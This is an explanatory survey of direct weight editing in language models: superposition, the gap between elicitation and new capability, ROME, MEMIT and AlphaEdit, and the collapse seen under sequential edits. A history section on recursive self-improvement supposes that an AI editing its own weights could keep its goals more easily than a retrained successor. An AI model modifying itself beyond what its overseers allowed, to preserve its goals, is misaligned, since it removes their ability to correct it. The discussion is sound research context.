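# How much capability can be gained by directly editing a trained neural network's weights

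## What it means to edit a network's weights, and what counts as a gain

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers normally set the weights by training, in which a program runs the network on a lot of data and repeatedly makes small changes to every weight to improve the outputs. In a weight edit, a person or a program instead works out new values for some of the weights and writes them into the trained network. Researchers have used such edits to correct single facts, to install hand-written algorithms and to merge several trained networks into one. Edits can change what a network does, but how much more capable they can make it is much less clear, partly because it is hard to define what should count as an edit or a gain.

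### Weights, layers and training

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers often several thousand long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each typically with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

Attention moves information between positions in the text. At every position, the layer multiplies the vector by three weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights, to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and every earlier one, and scores each position by how well they match. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to one and mixes the values in those proportions. In a sentence about a dog, the vector at the word "it" can pick up the information that "it" is a dog. A fourth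 matrix converts the mixture to the same length as the vector already at that position, and the layer adds the two together. The layer computes new shares for every input using the same matrices.

The feed-forward part works on each position separately. In its simplest form it computes FFN(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x). The matrix W₁ turns the vector x into a longer one, the function σ sets negative entries to zero or close to it, and W₂ brings the result back to the original length. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron. If x has 4,096 entries and the layer has 16,384 neurons, each of the two matrices holds about 67 million weights. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments that found the feed-forward parts crucial for storing facts, which is why much of the work on editing targets them. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into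 a probability for every token that could come next.

Training starts from weights that are close to random. The program shows the network some text, reads off the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Calculus then supplies the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way,

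new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient),

and repeats this over a vast number of examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, describe a training algorithm in general terms as a rule that takes the current weights and an example, or a batch of examples, and returns new weights. No engineer picks the value of any particular weight or notes down what it is for, and this is the main obstacle for anyone who later wants to change one on purpose.

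### Which changes count as edits

A weight edit is a change that someone calculates or chooses directly, rather than one produced by a long run of gradient steps on data. An edit can be any size and change any number of weights.

Fine-tuning, a shorter training run that starts from already trained weights, counts as training because the data and gradient steps determine the result, even though the weights may change very little. The distinction is less clear for some fact-editing methods, which run a brief optimisation to choose a layer's output and then calculate the weight change that produces it. They count as editing here because the weights themselves change in one calculated step.

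A low-rank update can be either fine-tuning or a weight edit, depending on how it is computed, because the term describes only the shape of the change. Multiplying each entry of one vector by each entry of another can produce a change to all 67 million weights in the matrix above, so the 20,480 numbers in the two vectors describe the whole change. LoRA, the common method of this kind, finds its vectors by gradient descent and so is a form of fine-tuning. When a formula supplies the vectors, as in the best-known method for rewriting a fact, the update is a weight edit.

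Random search is harder to classify as editing or training. A program tries random changes to the weights and keeps the one that tests best. A search with one or a few rounds counts as editing, because it uses no gradient and chooses the final change directly from a set of candidates. But the test scores carry information from data, so a search that runs for thousands of rounds, each starting from the previous round's best weights, is a form of training.

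A hypernetwork is a network that outputs weight changes for another network. It edits its target in a single pass, but it needs training first. Hu and colleagues consider the length of that training a drawback when a model needs continual edits. Any measure of the gain has to include the training time.

The definition excludes methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompts and steering, which adds a chosen vector to the network's activations while it runs. Some steering is still equivalent to a weight edit, because adding the same vector at the same place on every input has the same effect as changing a layer's bias terms, which are trained parameters.

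### Why an edit disturbs other behaviour

Editing a network is complicated because each neuron usually has many functions. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", and the network represents it as a direction in the space of its vectors. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and found that they pack in extra features when the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a small example with three features in a flat plane, their directions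 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting negative values to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which matches the input exactly. When all three are equally active, the directions cancel and the result looks the same as no features at all, but the arrangement works because this seldom happens when features are sparse.

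Suppose an edit makes the following layer add some output whenever the first feature is active. The edit can only act on the first feature's direction, and the second feature has a component of −½ along that direction. So when the second feature is active by itself, the layer subtracts half of the new output. Such unintended changes are called interference. Hu and colleagues derived the interference term for edits to facts and showed that it vanishes if the vectors for the stored facts are at right angles to one another, after a rescaling that evens out how the vectors usually vary. They then measured the overlap between these vectors in models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families and found it in every layer they examined, with less in the larger models.

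How far the toy picture applies to real networks is uncertain. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their small networks, and the later measurements in language models concern factual knowledge in particular. Superposition may also make weights harder to read. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study weights that arise from features sharing space. As Shi and colleagues summarise this preliminary work, the weight between two such features mixes the logic of the computation with the overlap of their directions. Someone who reads a weight matrix in order to improve it would have to separate the two.

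### Patches, elicitation and new capabilities

When an edit raises a network's score on a test, the gain can be one of three kinds. A patch corrects or adds one narrow item and improves little else. Elicitation makes a model reliably show an ability that its weights already supported. A new capability is an ability that the unedited model did not have in any usable form.

Two questions distinguish them. The first is whether performance improves on tasks that the edit did not target. If it does, the second is whether the unedited model could already succeed at those tasks, given many attempts or a better prompt.

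| Better on tasks the edit did not mention? | Could the unedited model already succeed? | The gain is |
|---|---|---|
| No | (does not matter) | a patch |
| Yes | Yes | elicitation |
| Yes | No | a new capability |

An edit that updates the name of a company's chief executive is a patch, even if the model also answers rephrased questions correctly, because those questions ask for the same fact. An edit meant to improve three-digit addition is more than a patch if it also lets the model add twelve-digit numbers. Whether that ability is new depends on how well the original model added twelve-digit numbers when given a few hundred tries.

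The question about many attempts comes from research on post-training, the stage of fine-tuning that follows a model's main training run. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call the behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget its accessible support. Some lie in basins, where ordinary sampling finds them reliably. Others lie in tails, where they are rare on one attempt but likely to appear in many. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Others sit behind barriers and require a series of unlikely intermediate steps. On this view, training elicits capability if it only shifts probability among behaviours within the accessible support, and creates capability if it changes the support itself.

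Their analysis also explains why elicitation can look like a leap. They consider training that rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, with a constant β setting the strength of the penalty. For two answers a and b, the best result under this rule satisfies

log(new odds of a against b) = log(old odds) + (reward of a − reward of b)/β.

If a model gives the correct answer a probability of one in a thousand and a single wrong answer the rest, the log of the correct answer's odds is about −6.9. If the formula's last term adds 5 to this, the correct answer's probability rises to about 13%; if it adds 9, the probability rises to about 89%. The score rises sharply even though the model could already produce the correct answer. A weight edit need not follow this formula, but a small change to a model that is already close to the right behaviour can have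 the same effect, so a large rise in a benchmark score is poor evidence of a new capability.

Some evidence suggests that much of what training adds after the main run is of this kind. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by Yue and colleagues that pretrained models match or beat their post-trained versions when both get enough attempts, even where the post-training used rewards that a program can check. *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) proves that a base model with unlimited computation and the whole fine-tuning dataset in its prompt can approximate its fine-tuned version to within a set error.

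Both halves of the test need limits, however. A transformer gives some probability to almost any string of tokens, so with unlimited attempts every success would count as elicitation. On multiple-choice questions, a few guesses are enough. The number of attempts therefore has to be finite, and the success rate has to beat guessing. The prompt needs limits because the model can learn from it. If the prompt contains an entire training set, the model's success reflects the prompt as much as the weights. A fair prompt may describe the task and ask for careful work, but it should not supply the missing method.

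Long tasks make it harder to tell elicitation from a new capability. If a model gets each step of a twenty-step job right half the time, it finishes the whole job about once in a million attempts. An edit that raises the success rate per step to 99% raises the rate for the whole job to 82%. This is elicitation if we score each step, but close to a new capability if we score the whole job. Li and Liu accept that the categories depend on the model, the sampling method, the scoring method and the budget. It is sensible to state all four each time, and not to treat elicitation as a lesser result, since someone who needs the twenty-step job done needs exactly this gain in reliability.

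Donoway and colleagues approach the same distinction by measuring how much information a model absorbs in fine-tuning. They point out that a hidden ability can look exactly like an absent one in the model's behaviour before fine-tuning. Their measure, excess description length, adds up the model's loss on each training example when first seen, then subtracts the total loss the trained model would have on the same number of new examples. The difference, in bits, is the useful structure that went into the weights. Teaching a new ability generally takes more bits than bringing out a hidden one, which may take very few. So when a weight edit that a few thousand numbers can describe produces a broad improvement, most of the ability was probably there already. This is only a rough guide, because their toy models include a case where a single example removes many bits of uncertainty about the underlying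 rule.

### From source code to weights

The idea of a machine that improves machines is older than modern neural networks. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) begins with the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". His sentence could describe a machine that changes itself or one that builds another. A talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2007), computer scientist Steve Omohundro's company, was more specific, describing a self-improving system as one that has a model of its own program, can reason about possible changes to it and can alter every aspect of itself.

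The version that shaped later debate came from Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008). He asked readers to imagine giving an AI the task of writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI uses such an algorithm itself and can install the improved one, so its ordinary work and the process that designs its mind become the same thing. Yudkowsky called this "rewriting your own source code in RAM" and contrasted it with inventing agriculture or science, which gave people more to think with but did not change their brains. He expected self-improvement either to accelerate sharply or to stall, with little in between. As an example of stalling, he gave a compiler (a program that translates code into a faster form), which can rewrite itself once, gain perhaps 50% in speed and never improve again.

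An early objection came from a reader called luzr, in the comments under the follow-up post, *Hard Takeoff*. luzr suspected that the code of a working AI would be small and already well optimised, while the mind would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients and connections. Rewriting the code would then gain little, and the AI might be as unable to reorganise its own network as people are to reorganise theirs. It could still build a better successor, but it would worry about whether the successor was friendly, just as humans worry about AI. This was close to an accurate description of today's language models. Another commenter replied that there is nothing magic about "self", and that an AI able to write a better AI need not start from scratch.

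Usage has since changed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping to train their successors. Simon Lermen argued in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* (2025) that such usage confuses two different things. In the narrow sense, which he takes from Yudkowsky, an AI understands its own workings and modifies them directly, with fast feedback. In AI-automated research, AI systems do the work that human researchers do now, by curating data, tuning settings and improving training environments, for models whose workings they don't understand. Such an AI might realise that its working memory is too small but not know how to enlarge it.

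Lermen's distinction ties direct modification to self-understanding, but weights can be edited directly without full self-understanding. A program can copy a block of layers or try random changes even if nobody knows what the weights mean, and editing facts requires understanding only one small part of the network. Much of what people have done to trained weights is direct modification of this kind.

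The size of the gains from direct editing matters because an AI that can improve by editing itself might keep its goals more easily than one that trains a successor, since the successor's goals would come from a new training run and could differ. Lermen thinks this is plausible for an AI that understands how its preferences are encoded, though whether actual edits preserve goals is a separate question.

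## Rewriting a single fact

The best-studied kind of weight edit changes one fact in a language model. Researchers write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle), and the edit replaces the object, for example changing Seattle to Paris. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Newer methods outperform it, but many still use a version of its formula. ROME also remains a clear example of calculating a weight change from a theory of what the weights do.

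### Finding where the model recalls a fact

Meng and colleagues first looked for the part of the network that retrieves the fact. Their technique, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the program stores every internal vector. In the second run, the program adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which obscures the subject, and the model usually stops answering "Seattle". The third run uses the same noise, but the program restores one vector, at one token and one layer, to its stored value. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried information the answer depends on.

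They did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, could complete correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring the outputs of several neighbouring feed-forward layers there brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

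### The feed-forward layer as a memory

A feed-forward layer computes W₂ σ(W₁x). Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that such a layer works as a memory, in which each neuron's incoming weights detect a pattern and its outgoing weights supply the content that goes with it. ROME uses a slightly different version of this idea and treats the whole second matrix, W₂, as one memory. The vector of neuron activations σ(W₁x) is the key, k, and the layer's output W₂k is the value, v. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.)

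One matrix can hold many such pairs. If the keys all have length one and are perpendicular to one another, the matrix can be built by multiplying each value by its own key and adding the results, v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …, where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying this matrix by k₁ returns exactly v₁, because every other term contains the product of two perpendicular keys, which is zero. When keys overlap, the matrix can only keep the total squared error small.

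To edit a fact, ROME needs a key for the subject and a value for the new object. It computes the key by running the model on short texts that end in the subject's name, reading the neuron activations at the last token, and averaging them over 50 random openings. It finds the value by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed and searching for an output vector that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris" when substituted for the layer's real output at that token. A second term in the loss penalises changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower.

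### Calculating the new weights

Write W for the matrix W₂. The new matrix W' should return v for the key k and disturb everything else in the memory as little as possible. The solution is

W' = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Here Wk is the layer's current output for the subject, so v − Wk is the correction needed. C is a square matrix that records how strongly the stored keys use each direction and how the directions vary together. Multiplying k by its inverse, C⁻¹, shrinks the parts of the key that lie in heavily used directions. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that W'k equals v exactly. The change is called "rank-one" because it is a column multiplied by a row, the simplest kind of low-rank update.

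To derive the update, let the columns of K and V hold the stored keys and values, with C = KKᵀ. If training has made W the best least-squares fit to these pairs, then WC = VKᵀ. Minimising the same squared error subject to W'k = v gives W'C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ, where Λ is an unknown vector (a Lagrange multiplier). Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W' − W)C = Λkᵀ, so W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, and the requirement W'k = v then fixes Λ. The stored values V cancel out, so the update can be computed without knowing them. Meng and colleagues estimated C from neuron activations on a sample of Wikipedia text.

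A two-dimensional example shows how the formula affects other keys. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, and let the edit send k = (0.6, 0.8) to v = (1, 0). The correction v − Wk is (0.4, −0.8). The key has length one, so the denominator is 1, and the new matrix has the rows (1.24, 0.32) and (−0.48, 0.36). For any other key q, the edit changes the output by the correction multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk), which here is the dot product of k and q.

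| Key | Output before | Output after | Share of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), the edited key | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | 100% |
| (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to it | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0% |
| (0.8, 0.6), similar to it | (0.8, 0.6) | (1.184, −0.168) | 96% |

The third row shows interference. If its key belongs to another subject, the edit has almost completely rewritten a fact about that subject. C can shift this damage to other keys but cannot always remove it. Suppose stored keys use the first direction more, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. A key of (1, 0) would then receive 21% of the correction instead of 60%, but (0.8, −0.6), which was unaffected before, would receive −49%.

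Real keys have thousands of entries and overlap much less. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, measured a cosine similarity of about 0.04 between the keys of different subjects in Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.88 to 0.92 between keys for the same subject in differently worded prompts. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. With C as the identity and keys of equal length, about 4% of a correction would leak to another subject and about 90% would carry over to a new wording, which is close to what an editor would want.

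The same property makes it harder to edit two facts about one subject. The key depends only on the subject, so Apple's chief executive and Apple's headquarters share a key and therefore a value vector. Liu and colleagues found that the random error such a vector could tolerate fell from about 93 to 23 units, while rewording the prompt as a question or an instruction shifted the layer's output by about 26. The model could complete the sentence used for the edit but failed when a user asked for the same fact. The researchers partly blame C, which magnifies small differences between wordings. Replacing C with the identity matrix cut the shift to about 17.

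### How often an edit works

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that a model initially finds unlikely. On GPT-J, which has six billion weights, the edit made the false answer more probable than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when the prompt was paraphrased. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the model preferred the right answer 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same statements matched the first two scores fairly closely, but the model then preferred the right answer for only 10.3% of the similar subjects. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote in free text that he had invented the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit.

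These scores only compare the probabilities of two answers. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether edited models give the right answer in normal use. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, applied one edit per question to the original model, and asked again. Earlier evaluations had reported about 96% success, but the six editing methods in this test averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat. Two of the six, which add separate memory modules and leave the original weights unchanged, lowered the average with scores of 1.2% and 21.6%. A corrected version of ROME scored 58.5% on that model and 69.1% on Llama-3-8b.

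The paper's controlled tests on 3,000 questions show how ROME's score on Llama-3-8b falls as the test gets more realistic. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Test condition | ROME's success |
|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% |
| Task instructions added to the prompt | 93.0% |
| Model continues from its own words | 85.1% |
| Another language model judges the whole answer | 78.3% |
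| Answer runs until the model stops by itself | 55.6% |

The third row removes teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", a model under teacher forcing is given "Horacio" before it has to produce "Coppola". The biggest drop comes from the last row, which no longer cuts the output to the length of the right answer. Earlier tests made that cut, which hid that edited models often kept repeating a name, or gave the right answer and then added something false. So part of the drop comes from models failing to stop cleanly rather than failing to store the fact, though the user gets a bad answer in both cases.

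*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found another weakness by asking edited models whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. Every editing method did much worse on these questions than on those whose answer was the new object. This suggests that an edit can teach a model to produce a word after a certain subject without changing what it treats as true.

### Whether it helps to know where a fact is

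ROME edits the layers that causal tracing picks out on average, and Meng and colleagues took its success as evidence for their account of where facts are stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this fact by fact. Using 652 facts that GPT-J could complete, they measured the correlation between how strongly tracing picked out a layer and how well editing that layer worked. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

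The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results explained another 0.1%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation presumably comes from poor results at the last layer. Tracing never added more than 3.2% in tests of other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact.

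Their proposed explanation is that an edit overrides a fact instead of replacing it. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports some support for this: in 46% of the cases examined, the original answer was still among the edited model's ten most likely tokens. These results come from models of modest size and simple factual prompts. But they show that we can't infer from a successful edit that we understood how the model stored the fact, and that a useful edit needs less understanding than one might expect.

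### What one edit leaves unchanged

If a footballer changes clubs, the league he plays in and the country he lives in may change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether an edited model reflects such consequences. Its six tests check, among other things, whether the new fact holds under another name for the subject, whether the model can combine it with other facts, and whether unrelated facts about the subject stay unchanged. The evaluation counted only edits that had worked and only questions whose underlying facts the unedited model could recall, so missing background knowledge could not explain a failure.

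Average scores ranged from 38% to 66%. Models nearly always applied the edit to the subject's other names, but they got its logical consequences right much less often. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on these consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, which have many more connections to update. On LLaMA, a model with seven billion weights, putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" beat ROME by 29 points on average. The model worked out the consequences much more often when it read the fact than when the fact was edited into its weights.

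*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that tests edited models on questions that chain two to four facts. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British Prime Minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should also change. After ROME edits, GPT-J recalled 88.3% of the new facts but answered only 7.4% of the chained questions. Before editing, it had answered 40.5% of the original versions. Prompting the edited model to reason in steps raised its score to 19.9%. Some of these questions needed up to four edits, so the test is harder than one that uses a single edit.

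He et al. tested single edits on GPT-J with two-step questions. When they edited the first fact in the chain, at layer 5, the model answered 28.3% correctly. When they edited the second fact at the same layer, it answered 3.9% correctly. They attribute the gap to the order in which the model processes the question. It works out the intermediate answer (the Prime Minister's name, say) in its early layers and looks up the next fact later, so it has already passed layer 5 when it needs the second fact. Moving the edit to layer 20 raised accuracy to 10.0% for second-fact edits but cut it to 3.3% for first-fact edits. Copying the edit into six layers brought the average for both cases to 31.6%, roughly double the result for layer 5 alone, but the share of similar subjects left intact fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the model's text became repetitive.

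Editing a fact also leaves the reversed statement unchanged. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. This is because the first edit responds to the key for "Space Needle", and a prompt that begins with Seattle produces a different key.

Newer editors have improved on some of this. In tests on 100 facts about popular subjects, *SUIT* (2025) compared three later methods, which got only 19% to 26% of logical consequences right. All three scored zero on one kind of two-step question, which is odd enough that the test may be partly responsible. Another approach is to edit the consequences too. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to extend an edit, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes a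 method that edits the changed facts in a chain together, with a relative gain of 9.4% over the best earlier method on MQuAKE. This approach amounts to making several coordinated edits, and someone has to work out which ones are needed. It also multiplies the number of edits, which is a problem because Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that two standard methods fail after about 2,000 edits made one after another.

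The most promising result comes from training rather than a calculated edit. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) studied facts added by small LoRA fine-tuning runs to three models with seven or eight billion weights. The models recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time but used them correctly in only about 30% of two-step questions where the new fact came first. When the new fact changed a person's citizenship, for example, the middle-layer vector at the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" still resembled the old country. On Qwen2.5-7B, replacing that vector with the one the model produces when reading the new country's name raised accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions from 21–28% to about 55%. Adding a training term that pushes the vector in that direction raised two-step accuracy to 62–71%, compared with 51–54% for the unedited models on facts they had already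 learned. After this training, the models gave wrong answers for 34–54% of the closely related facts they had previously gotten right, though plain fine-tuning did worse.

### A patch, even when it works

A successful ROME edit is a patch, because it does not improve performance on tasks it did not target. It changes the model's answer to one question and its paraphrases, but it often fails to update answers that follow from the new fact, and it sometimes damages neighbouring facts. The facts in the CounterFact dataset are false, so successfully inserting them makes the model less accurate.

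Better propagation would make an edit more useful, but it wouldn't add a new capability. When an edited model answers a two-step question, it combines the new fact with a skill it already had. Shi's experiment shows this: giving the unedited Qwen model a clean vector for the intermediate entity raised its accuracy on the fill-in questions from 51% to 68%. A sentence in the prompt can supply the same missing fact, so the advantage of a perfect edit would be not having to repeat that sentence.

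Correcting a single fact could plausibly help with many tasks. For example, a model that is wrong about how a common programming function behaves will write many faulty programs, and correcting that belief might fix all of them. The benchmarks here use encyclopedic facts and trivia, so they provide no evidence about this. It is also unclear how to extend ROME from facts to skills. Meng and colleagues did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and a skill such as long division has no subject whose name could supply the key.

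## Applying thousands of edits

Keeping a model up to date takes many edits. A developer can calculate the changes for many facts together (batch editing) or add each fact as it arrives (sequential editing). Early sequential methods caused editing collapse, the loss of a model's general abilities, after a few hundred or a few thousand edits. Newer methods largely prevent this for short facts, but even thousands of harmless edits might not make the model more capable.

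### How collapse happens

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, drew four random samples of 1,000 facts from CounterFact and used ROME to edit them into GPT-J and GPT-2 XL one at a time. At first almost every edit worked, but the model slowly lost earlier edits, facts about similar subjects, and accuracy on simple language tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Then, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit caused new edits to start failing, erased nearly all the earlier ones, and left the model unable to do the language tasks. After these "disabling edits", the layer's weights were on average about 400 times as far from their original values as after normal edits.

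Part of the problem was specific to ROME. According to *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by Gupta's group traced failures to ROME's use of two different versions of the key vector in one formula.

The more general cause of the gradual damage is that small leaks from many edits add up. As the previous section explained, about 4% of a correction might leak to an unrelated subject. If 1,000 edits leaked this much in random directions, the leaks would partly cancel, but their sum would typically be 0.04 × √1,000, or about 1.3 times the size of one full correction, which is enough to overwrite a fact that nobody edited.

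### Calculating many edits together

MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published in 2023, extends ROME to many facts and spreads the changes over several layers. For one layer, let the columns of K and V hold the keys and target values of the new facts, and let K₀ hold the keys of the knowledge to preserve. MEMIT looks for the weight change Δ that minimises

λ₁‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² + λ₂‖ΔK₀‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The first term measures how far the edited layer misses its new targets, and the second how much its outputs change for existing keys. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them.

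Write R = V − WK for the corrections that the new facts need, and C = K₀K₀ᵀ as before. Setting the derivative to zero gives λ₁(R − ΔK)Kᵀ = λ₂ΔC, so

Δ = λ₁RKᵀ(λ₁KKᵀ + λ₂C)⁻¹.

ROME requires the layer to match its target exactly. MEMIT allows a small error when an exact match would disturb too much else, which matters when thousands of targets must share the same matrix. Liu and colleagues' work on sequential editing shows that ROME's formula is the limiting case as λ₁ goes to infinity.

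When λ₂ grows without bound instead, the result is close to AlphaEdit, a method Fang and colleagues published in 2025. AlphaEdit multiplies the weight change by a projection matrix P, which removes the part of a key that lies in directions existing knowledge uses. For an existing key k₀, Pk₀ is zero, so the layer's output stays the same. Suppose all existing keys lie along (1, 0) and the new key is (0.6, 0.8). The projection reduces the new key to (0, 0.8), so the edit must produce the whole correction from the second entry, and the weight change must be 25% larger than it would be without the projection. If the new key also lay along (1, 0), the edit would be impossible.

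Real keys use nearly every direction to some extent. AlphaEdit therefore estimates each direction's use from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and restricts edits to the least-used directions.

### Why sequential edits pile up

Liu and colleagues compared sequential and batch editing on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they added CounterFact facts one at a time, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits, and the model lost accuracy on the edited facts and on sentiment classification. Batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits. The layers could therefore hold that many edits, and the failure came from how the sequential methods combined them.

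The researchers attribute this to how fast the weights can grow. They prove an upper limit on how much a matrix's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, can grow after t edits. In the table, r is the length of the largest correction and k is the length of the longest key. The smallest eigenvalue of C, written m, measures how large the existing keys' components are in the direction where they are weakest overall, and α is a similar minimum for the average key.

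| How an update treats earlier edits | Limit on growth after t edits | Example: growth after 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them (ROME, MEMIT) | (r / 2√m) × t | 5,000 |
| Protects their keys (AlphaEdit) | (rk / α) × (1 + log t) | 8.8 |
| Solves for all edits together (batch) | rk / α | 0.9999 |

The example in the last column is a layer with a single weight, where C and every key equal 1 and every edit requires a correction of 1. An update that ignores earlier edits adds 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each time. An update that protects earlier keys adds 1/(t + 1) at step t, because each earlier edit makes the weight harder to move. After t edits, the batch solution totals t/(t + 1), which never exceeds 1 because one shared change satisfies all the edits.

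This example is a worst case because it assumes that every edit needs the same correction, however far the weight has already moved, whereas real corrections point in many directions. The two smaller limits also assume that the edits' keys span the whole key space, but 10,000 keys cannot span Llama's 14,336 dimensions. So the theorem does not guarantee stability at the scale of the experiments.

The measurements still follow the predicted order. In a separate test on GPT-J, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* that 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the norm of one matrix from 106 to 20,947. The sum of the absolute values of its weights rose less than sixfold, so relatively few weights must account for most of the growth in the norm.

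Several methods try to repair each update after calculating it, for example by deleting its smallest entries. Liu and colleagues prove that such repairs inherit the growth limit of the underlying method. In their tests, the repairs delayed collapse by a few hundred edits at most.

### A sequential rule that matches batch editing

Liu and colleagues then derived an update that gives the batch solution after every single edit. Let A = λ₁KKᵀ + λ₂C for the edits so far, so that the batch solution satisfies ΔA = λ₁RKᵀ. A new edit with key k and correction r turns A into A' = A + λ₁kkᵀ and adds λ₁rkᵀ to the right-hand side. The new solution Δ' must therefore satisfy

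Δ'A' = ΔA + λ₁rkᵀ = ΔA' + λ₁(r − Δk)kᵀ,

and multiplying by the inverse of A' gives

Δ' = Δ + λ₁(r − Δk)kᵀA'⁻¹.

Here r is the correction that the original weights would need, and Δk is what earlier edits already contribute for this key. Subtracting Δk keeps the edits from adding up to too large a correction. In the one-weight example, the first edit gives Δ = 1/2. The second edit divides the remaining 1/2 by A' = 3 and adds the result, 1/6, which brings the total to 2/3, the same as the batch answer for two edits. Without the subtraction, the formula becomes the rule that only protects earlier keys.

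The program must store the original weights and a running version of A, but not the list of past edits, so its memory use does not grow as edits are added. A fast version took about nine hours to make 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B on one GPU, compared with 15 to 28 hours for five other methods. But rounding errors build up in the fast version. On Qwen3-8B, 81.2% of its edits worked at the end, compared with 91.3% for a slower version that recalculates the total change from the original weights each time and matches batch editing exactly. The proof covers layers edited independently. If a change to one layer alters the keys of the next, the match is only approximate, although a variant that recalculates its targets as it goes did slightly better than batch editing there.

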